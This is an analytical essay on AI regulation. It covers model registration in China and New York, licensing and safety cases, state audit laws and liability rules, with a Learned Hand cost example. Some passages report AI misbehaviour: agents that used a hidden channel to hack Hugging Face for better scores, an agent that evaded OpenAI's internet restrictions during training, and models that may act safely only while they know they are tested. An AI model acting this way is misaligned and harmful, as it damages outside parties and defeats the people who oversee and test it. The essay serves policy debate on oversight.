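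The companies went further than the governments in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to be open about how they carry out their safety frameworks. They also agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, again "as appropriate". A government could learn much of what a register would hold this way, but a company could still choose not to tell it about a model. Registration therefore counts as weakened, because the commitments include a voluntary form of disclosure without a duty to announce a model.

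### China's filing system

At least one government at Bletchley, China's, already required some companies to file details of their algorithms. Its Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services took effect on 1 March 2022 and require filings from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people, such as news feeds and video apps. Within ten working days of launching a service, the provider must submit its name, the kind of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm and its own assessment of the algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If the papers are complete, the regulator issues a filing number within 30 working days, and the provider must display it.

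The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, extended this duty to chatbots, image generators and similar services with the same kind of public influence, and added a security assessment. They exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer the service to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

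The Chinese system also helps officials trace and control services that shape what the public reads and watches, which is a different purpose from the one the scientists had in mind. Officials learn which services reach the public, but not necessarily how much compute went into a model or whether it could help someone build a weapon. For generative AI, the procedure also goes beyond registration in practice. Regulators test a chatbot's answers before launch, and a company normally waits until they accept its filing.

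Ya-Qin Zhang says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' account of the Venice meeting, that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. His claim cannot apply to either of these sets of rules, because both were in force before the scientists met at Ditchley. If there was any influence, the rules may have influenced the statements, since several signatories worked in China and presumably knew the filing system.

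### New York's register of developers

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that finalized it on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Companies must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

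The duty to register applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a company based elsewhere is covered if its model is developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. Some academic research at the state's accredited colleges is exempt. The revenue test leaves a larger gap, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales does not have to register, even if its model is as capable as any on the market. Such a start-up must still publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

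The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statute that sets out what a company has to file, lists the company's names, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, its main owners and three contacts, but nothing about its models. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. A company would file the same information whether it had one frontier model or ten, unless DIGIT uses its power to ask for more. A developer has to renew its statement every two years, after a material change, and when ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else, though even then the statute does not require it to identify the model.

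So New York registers developers, whereas the scientists wanted governments to register models. The state gets information about the models in other ways. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. As Infobae reported in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the largest companies must also send DIGIT a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

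The quarterly summaries are New York's best way to find out about models that nobody outside the company has seen, but they are slow. Under the current guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so officials might not learn until late April about a model that staff began using in early January. A filing at the start of training, as the Beijing signatories wanted, would have reached officials months before anyone used the model.

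The sanctions are also modest. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but the penalty in this part of the law is $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. The daily fine comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of certain other duties, such as incident reporting, and up to $3 million for each later one. The state may also act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

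The state has taken some steps to ensure that the filings are read. Large developers pay for DIGIT's work, and a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help it review their safety frameworks. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 and was still hiring for it. Officials can also get information from sources other than the companies. Members of the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT, and the attorney general's office has encouraged AI employees to come forward, as Crowell & Moring noted in *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

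New York's system therefore falls well short of the scientists' demand. The European Union's notification duty and a former US reporting rule, both triggered by a compute threshold, come closer to registering the models themselves.

### Objections to registration

A common complaint about rules of this kind is that they require too much work from companies. Hochul made a version of it when she signed the original RAISE bill, writing in a memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Vague duties are burdensome because a company cannot tell when it has done enough. Registration can be one of the more precise duties, and a legal department could complete New York's form from records it already has.

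The register that Bengio and colleagues describe would take more work, since it includes data sets and continues throughout a model's life. They want to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from needless bureaucracy, and to concentrate on the few systems trained on "billion-dollar supercomputers". Even a long form is a minor expense for a company that can afford such a computer. Dealing with several governments is a more serious burden. New York, for example, requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Such differences are a good reason to have a single national register, but they don't justify having no register at all.

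Developers do not want competitors or foreign spies to learn what they are training and where. A government database of every large training run would attract hackers, and a leak would do more damage if the contents were more useful. The authority could reduce the risk by collecting only what it needs and keeping the technical details separate from the public list. The verification methods that the scientists proposed in Venice might also help, because they were meant to preserve privacy.

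Critics outside the industry may worry that a register will inform only officials. New York will publish the names of registered developers, but the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The scientists asked for governments to have visibility, so confidential filings would meet their demand. But journalists and researchers would find it hard to learn whether officials had ignored a warning. Regular statistics on the filings and the authority's responses would help without exposing any company's secrets.

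Open-source developers have particular reason to dislike the Ditchley wording. A volunteer who adapts a downloaded model may not know how capable it is, and the original developer does not know who holds copies. If every volunteer had to register, many would probably give up or ignore the rule. A more practical rule would require registration by the original developer before release, and by anyone who later makes the model substantially more capable or runs it on a very large scale. Officials would no longer try to count every copy, which no government could do anyway, but they would have little idea where a dangerous open model was running.

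Opponents also fear that registration will lead to licensing. Once officials have a list of advanced models, they may want the power to refuse a model that alarms them, and a government can turn a filing into an approval by delaying its acceptance. China's treatment of generative AI shows that this can happen. New York's law gives more protection, because its registration provisions list no grounds on which DIGIT could reject a complete and truthful statement. Clear limits of this kind, with a deadline for accepting a filing, would help to keep a register from becoming a licensing system by accident. They would not reassure opponents who expect legislators to introduce licensing deliberately, as Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to do.

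## Licensing and proof of safety before training or release

A company that has registered a model may keep building and selling it, whatever officials think of the registration. The scientists also wanted the company to convince someone else that the model was safe. They proposed three versions of this requirement, which differ in strictness: an outside audit, a safety case and a licence. American legislators have so far enacted only the audit requirement.

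### Audits, safety cases and licences

An auditor examines a company's models or practices and reports on them, and the company can keep working in the meantime. The Ditchley signatories wanted such audits to be compulsory. Bengio and colleagues want auditors on site from the start of a model's development, with "white-box" access to its inner workings and permission to fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see what it could do if somebody trained away its refusals. The Venice signatories also wanted auditors to have access to the developer's staff and records.

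In a safety case, the developer must argue that its system is safe. Bengio and colleagues want the safety case to contain falsifiable claims, identify hazards, describe the protections against them and show that the system will not cross certain red lines. The developer carries the burden of proof, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the system does not count as safe. Bengio and colleagues put the burden on developers because current tests easily miss problems, and because developers know their own systems well, whereas governments may lack the expertise.

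A licence makes the work unlawful until somebody grants permission. Without one, a developer could submit a poor safety case and carry on.

The Ditchley signatories wanted proof of safety "to regulators' satisfaction" before deployment and, for the most advanced models, also during training. Two of the conveners went further in CHAI's accompanying press release. Bengio called on developers to demonstrate safety "before training and deploying" their systems, and Russell said that those who could not "cannot build or deploy their systems."

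The consensus paper's demand that governments "must be prepared to license" AI development covers only "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous systems that could circumvent human control. Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to be prepared to halt the development and deployment of such systems "in response to worrying capabilities", until adequate protections are ready. They wanted governments to build these powers immediately for later use, and did not propose licensing the chatbots of 2024. They also did not specify a test for whether a system had become exceptionally capable, so a government could accept the demand in full and keep postponing the first licence.

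The Venice version is more tentative. In the text that Gardels prints, states "could require" developers to have independent experts approve their safety case before further training or deployment. This would apply only to models above an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below it would need only limited testing. The signatories also suggested that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do.

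### One model from plan to release

None of these texts sets out a full procedure. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) supplies many of the missing steps. David Krueger, who co-wrote it, also signed the consensus paper. Suppose a company plans a model that will be better at programming and laboratory science than any model on sale.

The company first lists the hazards. Wasil and colleagues offer eight categories as examples, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, economic shock and loss of control. For each hazard, the company describes how the harm could happen. For example, a customer with little training might get the model to explain how to grow a pathogen, or the model might copy itself out of the data centre.

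The regulator sets a limit for each risk. Wasil and colleagues suggest 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. They offer these numbers only as illustrations and give no time period, so a real regulator would have to say whether the limit applied to a year or to the model's whole life. The regulator should set the limits before it sees the company's results, so that the company can't argue for whatever limit its model happens to meet.

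The company then gathers evidence, some of it from the model's behaviour. Specialists may try to extract dangerous instructions, for example. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train the model on a task and an expert checks the result, so the expert will notice if the model has learned to say what the novice wants to hear. Other evidence comes from inside the model. Wasil and colleagues describe a test in which a developer examines, say, 100 models. An unknown number of them follow instructions only when they detect close supervision. All the models give the same answers, so the developer has to find the deceptive ones with tools that examine their internal workings. A developer that fails this test cannot claim that its tools would detect deception in its own product.

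The company also describes its computer security, safety culture and emergency plans. Before training, much of the safety case consists of predictions and evidence from earlier models. It becomes more specific as the company tests unfinished versions of the new model.

Outside experts review the case on the regulator's behalf, repeat some of the tests and look for gaps in the argument. The regulator can approve the next stage, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, for example that customers use the model only on the company's own servers. If a doubt remains, the company has to do more work or accept a refusal. Bengio and colleagues also propose holding the company liable if its safety claims later prove false.

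After release, the company checks whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold. If the case relied on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, and users found a way around it, the company would have to revise the case. The regulator could suspend the licence until the company did so.

### Where the comparison with aircraft and medicines breaks down

Other industries already work in roughly this way. A drug company usually needs permission to test a drug on people and again to sell it, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate for its design before airlines can carry passengers in the aircraft. Bengio and colleagues cite aviation, medical devices and defence software as models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also compared AI models to aeroplanes in June 2026. He wanted the release of AI models "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety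 standards, according to Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026).

But engineers in these industries can often calculate a risk that they could never observe directly. Wasil and colleagues note that the designer of a nuclear reactor must show that the core will be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers calculate this figure from how often pumps and valves fail and how those failures combine. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model fails, so they depend much more on testing.

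Evaluations can reveal dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", as Bengio and colleagues put it. A model that fails a task in testing may succeed in a slightly different setting or with better tools. If testers ask a model 300,000 independent questions and get no dangerous answer, they can be 95 percent confident that it gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1 in 100,000 questions of that kind. This estimate applies to questions chosen at random, but an attacker keeps looking for one that works.

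Bengio and colleagues also raised the possibility that an advanced model might recognise an evaluation and behave well until it ends, unlike a drug, whose chemistry is the same inside a trial as outside it. By September 2026, OpenAI was advising developers to track whether their models notice that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

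General-purpose AI models also have a wider range of uses than aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". An aircraft maker knows that its product will carry passengers between airports, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether the next customer will use it for homework or to run a chemical plant.

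If a regulator took the limit of 1 in 100,000 literally, it would probably have to refuse every advanced model, and licensing would amount to a ban. But accepting test results at face value would mean granting licences on evidence too weak to support them. Bengio and colleagues propose large safety margins, so that a developer stops well before reaching the capability people fear. They also note that a limited system is easier to prove safe, so people who expect slow progress have little reason to oppose the rule. Both points are sound while models are far from the red lines, but they help less as models get closer.

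These scientists would not necessarily consider it a failure to refuse every advanced model. Bengio and colleagues expect to need "extreme governance measures" if safety remains too difficult to ensure, and Russell's comment to CHAI implies the same. The main disagreement is therefore over what should happen when nobody can prove whether a model is safe. People who think a catastrophe is fairly likely will see the lack of proof as the best reason to stop, but those who think it unlikely will find it unreasonable to stop useful work for lack of a proof that no company can provide.

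### What ministers and companies agreed in Seoul

Of the summit declarations, the Seoul Ministerial Statement came closest to this demand. In the text reproduced by the Australian government, ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. A government could do that by funding a testing institute. The wording doesn't require companies to give testers access to their models, or set any consequences for a bad result.

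The companies' commitments are closer to what the scientists wanted. Like the Ditchley demand, their pledge to stop at an intolerable level of risk covers development as well as release. But each company judges the risk itself. In the text announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, each company promises to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

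| Text | Who sets the limit | Who judges the evidence | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley statement | Not stated | Regulators | Regulators, by implication |
| Consensus paper | Governments | Governments, with outside experts and auditors | Governments, for exceptionally capable systems |
| Venice statement | Not settled; the signatories wanted more scientific consensus first | Independent experts, above the early-warning threshold | States that choose to require approval |
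| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Governments, with companies and researchers | External evaluators | Nobody named |
| Company commitments | Each company, with outside input | Each company | Each company |

Proof of safety therefore counts as weakened, because the companies accepted a voluntary version. Outside audits also count as weakened, because the ministers promised only to promote them. Licensing is absent, because neither the declarations nor the commitments mention any form of government permission.

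The companies had to turn their pledge into written policies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared three of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment, and the companies can revise them. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. People inside the companies decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, Google DeepMind uses internal councils, and Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to a trust it set up.

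These internal limits sometimes stop work. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about its models' behaviour, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But the company also decides when it has enough evidence to go ahead.

### The licensing debate of 2023

US politicians and AI companies were discussing licensing before the scientists met at Ditchley. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Microsoft also supported licences for highly capable models. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated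 general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before release and report incidents. Congress did not enact the framework.

OpenAI set out its position in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), six days after Altman's testimony. The company wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects could develop systems below a "significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". Bengio and colleagues later made a similar distinction between exceptionally capable systems and the rest.

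Critics replied that licences protect the companies that already lead the market. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulators. Part of the argument is that a licence application costs roughly the same for large and small companies, so it burdens small ones more. Regulators also tend to learn what good practice looks like from the companies they already supervise, so a newcomer that works differently may wait longer for approval.

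People still made this charge three years later. In November 2026 Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said that regulating frontier laboratories would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also objected that Amodei, who had explained at length how to align AI, had not said how to align the officials who could switch it off.

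With a high threshold, ordinary start-ups would never need a licence. The threshold would be less help to a company about to reach the frontier, the competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear. A regulator could reduce this problem with fixed deadlines, fees based on revenue and reviewers who do not work for a rival. Published grounds for refusal and a right of appeal to a court would limit officials' power. Incumbents would still have an advantage, but industries such as medicines have kept licensing despite it.

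The motives of OpenAI and Microsoft do not show whether licensing would make people safer. The charge of self-interest is weaker against the consensus paper, because most of the researchers who wrote it worked at universities, although a few had founded or advised AI companies.

### Audits under state law

Illinois was the first American state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A company that becomes large enough later has 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

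The bill covered in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* requires a developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks and an auditor to check whether the developer has complied with it. Despite the article's title, the auditor does not have to test the models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as confirming "compliance with their own standards". A developer that promises to test once a year whether its model can help with biological weapons, and does so, can pass even if experts think it should test every month.

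The audits are still an improvement on unverified promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes companies moving from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their procedures work. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Readers could see which companies had let outsiders examine the models as well as the paperwork.

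Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, Rewind 93.5 reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* when the legislature passed it. New York's legislators had approved a similar audit clause for the RAISE Act, but the clause was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had considerable influence, according to the NYU Stern Center. California's equivalent law, SB 53, also lacks annual audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

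The developer hires the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. AI auditing is also a young profession with few agreed methods. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with this part of the problem. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 9 September 2026, creating a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. CNA's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* reported that the bills OpenAI supported covered subjects including independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Neither article mentions a duty to obtain permission before training or releasing a model.

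OpenAI said it had not previously endorsed some of the California bills but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. On the same day, it asked Congress for independent assessments and for evaluation "gates" before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a gate would be close to a licence if a government agency had to approve deployment, but little more than the Seoul pledge if the company could decide alone.

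### Voluntary review in Washington

The US federal government has kept its pre-release review of powerful AI models voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on the review in June 2026. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for it, but after objections from industry the final order allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that under the framework that followed, companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release. Because they can decline, the government cannot use the review to hold a model back.

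On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The external auditor gives an outsider a role, as the scientists wanted, but the government has no veto. Amodei welcomed such initiatives but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

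### Safety cases inside the companies

A day before the accord, OpenAI adopted much of the scientists' language. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it will be difficult to make such a case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

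OpenAI had practical reasons to worry about training. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in September another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot during training. These incidents support the Ditchley signatories' decision to demand proof during training, because proof required only before release would come too late if a model did damage while being trained. They also make systems that could circumvent human control, the consensus paper's condition for licensing, seem less distant than in 2024.

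OpenAI does not say who should require the documentation. Under its guidelines, the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Three vetoes are better than one, but all three reviewers work for a company that loses money when training stops. The guidelines also do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express.

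The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considered the plan far better than current practice and wanted to extend the veto to board members and technical staff. He doubted that even the full list of measures would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Common standards would make it harder for each company to choose its own limit, but the industry would still set the limits.

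By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before customers receive it. Its internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a board committee may oversee them.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. They wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that progress beyond successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The proposal is close to the Venice demand, but, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, it leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do. The main measure would be perplexity, which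 reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify those OpenAI has published.

Amodei published a more specific plan the same day. According to InfoCom, companies would assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it, and government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests. The plan would license testers rather than models, but the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safety. Some critics still consider this too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

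A power to block a model is also weaker than a licence in that the company can continue work until the regulator objects, rather than having to wait for approval. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore hold up the work under licensing, but would let it continue under a power to block. Amodei's outline contains elements of both, because companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. Congress would therefore have to specify whether a company may proceed when the tests are inconclusive.

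## Legal liability for foreseeable harm

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm one has caused. Unlike audits and licences, it applies after something has gone wrong, but a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. This demand needed fewer new institutions than the others, since countries already have courts that award compensation. The demand appears only in the consensus paper.

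### What the scientists asked for

Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to make the developers and owners of frontier models "legally accountable" for harm from their models that could be "reasonably foreseen and prevented". Both conditions must be met. If a criminal uses a model to write threatening letters, the developer could have foreseen the harm but could hardly have prevented it, because any program that can write letters can write threatening ones. If a model explains how to disable a hospital's computers, and a simple filter would have blocked the answer, the harm was both foreseeable and preventable.

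The word "owners" extends the duty beyond the company that trained the model, so a firm that bought a frontier model would also be liable. The authors do not say how to divide liability between the two.

They add that the duty includes harms that "foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict". Without this addition, a developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, because nobody programmed the model to act as it did and no test had revealed the behaviour. This defence would be stronger the less the company understood its model. The addition shifts attention from the model's act to the company's decision to deploy it. Someone who lets an untrained guard dog loose in a playground can foresee that it may bite a child, even without being able to predict which one. Courts already reason in much this way in negligence cases, where the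 defendant usually must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not the exact chain of events.

A harder question is how specific the foresight must be. If it were enough to know that powerful models do unexpected things, developers would be liable for almost everything their models did. Statements by the companies' own leaders might help to show more specific foresight. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that non-profits sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other developers in California in November 2026, arguing that the companies could not realistically stop catastrophes their executives had predicted. The non-profits want to freeze development, but an injured person could use the same predictions as evidence that a harm was foreseeable.

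The paper's wording became more cautious between 2023 and 2024. The version that Insurance Journal quoted a week before the Bletchley summit called on governments to "mandate that companies are legally liable" for such harms. The published paper recommends that regulators start by clarifying who is responsible under existing liability law, which a government could do without a new statute.

### What a claimant has to prove

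Most legal systems combine three liability rules. One is fault-based liability, which common-law countries call negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused damage. The consensus paper's phrase "reasonably foreseen and prevented" comes close to this standard. With AI, most of the evidence of carelessness is on the developer's computers, and an outsider may struggle to show why a model did what it did.

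Under strict liability, a company is liable for damage it causes even if it took every sensible precaution. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where the claimant has to show only that the activity caused the damage.

Product liability is a form of strict liability for things that people make and sell. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is generally defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is easier to judge for a kettle than for a chatbot. In many American states, a claimant who challenges a product's design must also show that a safer design was feasible, which makes the case similar to a negligence claim.

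| Rule | What the claimant proves | Effect of the defence that nobody could have predicted the model's act |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Lack of reasonable care, damage, and the link between them | Strong, unless deploying the model was itself careless |
| Strict liability | The activity caused the damage | Weak, if the harm is of the kind that makes the activity dangerous |
| Product liability | A defect, damage, and the link between them | Limited; EU law has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time |

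### When a precaution is worth its cost

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Under his test, a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, its burden should be compared with the expected loss it prevents.

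Suppose a developer is about to release an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. Without a monitoring system, the agent has a 2 percent chance each year of shutting down a payment network and causing a $3 billion loss. Monitoring costs $20 million a year and reduces the chance to 0.5 percent. It therefore prevents an expected loss of 1.5 percent of $3 billion, or $45 million a year, so the developer would be careless to skip it. Buying it is also in the developer's own interest, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, while one that skips monitoring can expect to pay 2 percent of $3 billion, or $60 million a year, in damages.

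If monitoring cost $50 million instead, a developer that skipped it would not be negligent, and the owners of the payment network would bear their own loss. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate them. It would still skip the monitoring, which would save only $45 million, but it would have to count $60 million a year in expected damages as a cost of selling the agent. If the agent earned less than that, the developer would be better off not selling it. Strict liability therefore affects whether a company releases a model, as well as how carefully it does so.

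Both rules assume that the developer can pay. The second column below shows a rarer but much larger harm caused by a developer with $10 billion in assets.

| | Harm the developer can pay for | Harm larger than its assets |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $20 million | $20 million |
| Yearly chance of harm, without and with the precaution | 2% and 0.5% | 0.1% and 0.025% |
| Loss | $3 billion | $300 billion |
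| Expected loss prevented | $45 million | $225 million |
| Most the developer can pay | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damages if it skips the precaution | $60 million | $10 million |

In the second case the precaution is worth more than eleven times its cost, and any court would call the developer careless for omitting it. But a bankrupt company loses $10 billion whether the damage is $10 billion or $300 billion, so skipping the precaution saves it $20 million and adds only $10 million to the damages it can expect to pay. Liability therefore stops deterring developers when the harm becomes catastrophic, which is the kind of harm that worried these scientists most.

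Compulsory insurance is one proposed remedy. If the law required cover for the full $300 billion, a fair premium would be $300 million a year without the precaution and $75 million with it, so the developer would spend the $20 million. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's work. However, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and they would probably refuse to cover losses of that size. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by requiring reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a common pool, but it also caps what they owe. Another proposal, from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is for courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

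A court would also need to estimate P, but nobody has reliable figures for how often an advanced model will fail. Judges would more likely ask whether the company had followed good industry practice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of their hacking ability. According to the court complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 1,200 agents communicated over a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack to look for data that would improve their scores. OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers that normally stop high-risk cyber activity.

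Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to fight long court cases against the largest developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He asked OpenAI for computing power worth $100 million to develop better defences, and for a full record of what the agents had done. When Jacobs described these requests in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either, though Delangue said the two sides were having good talks.

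On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an outside non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation, but not for damages. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to respond to the attack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

If Hugging Face did ask for compensation, negligence would be a promising basis. Some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment, according to Jacobs, and a court can compare such a mistake with what a careful company would have done. The defence that nobody could have predicted the attack looks weak, because a company that tests whether its agents can break into computers can foresee that they may break into the wrong ones. LASST goes beyond alleging carelessness and claims that OpenAI knew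 hundreds of agents were misbehaving without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

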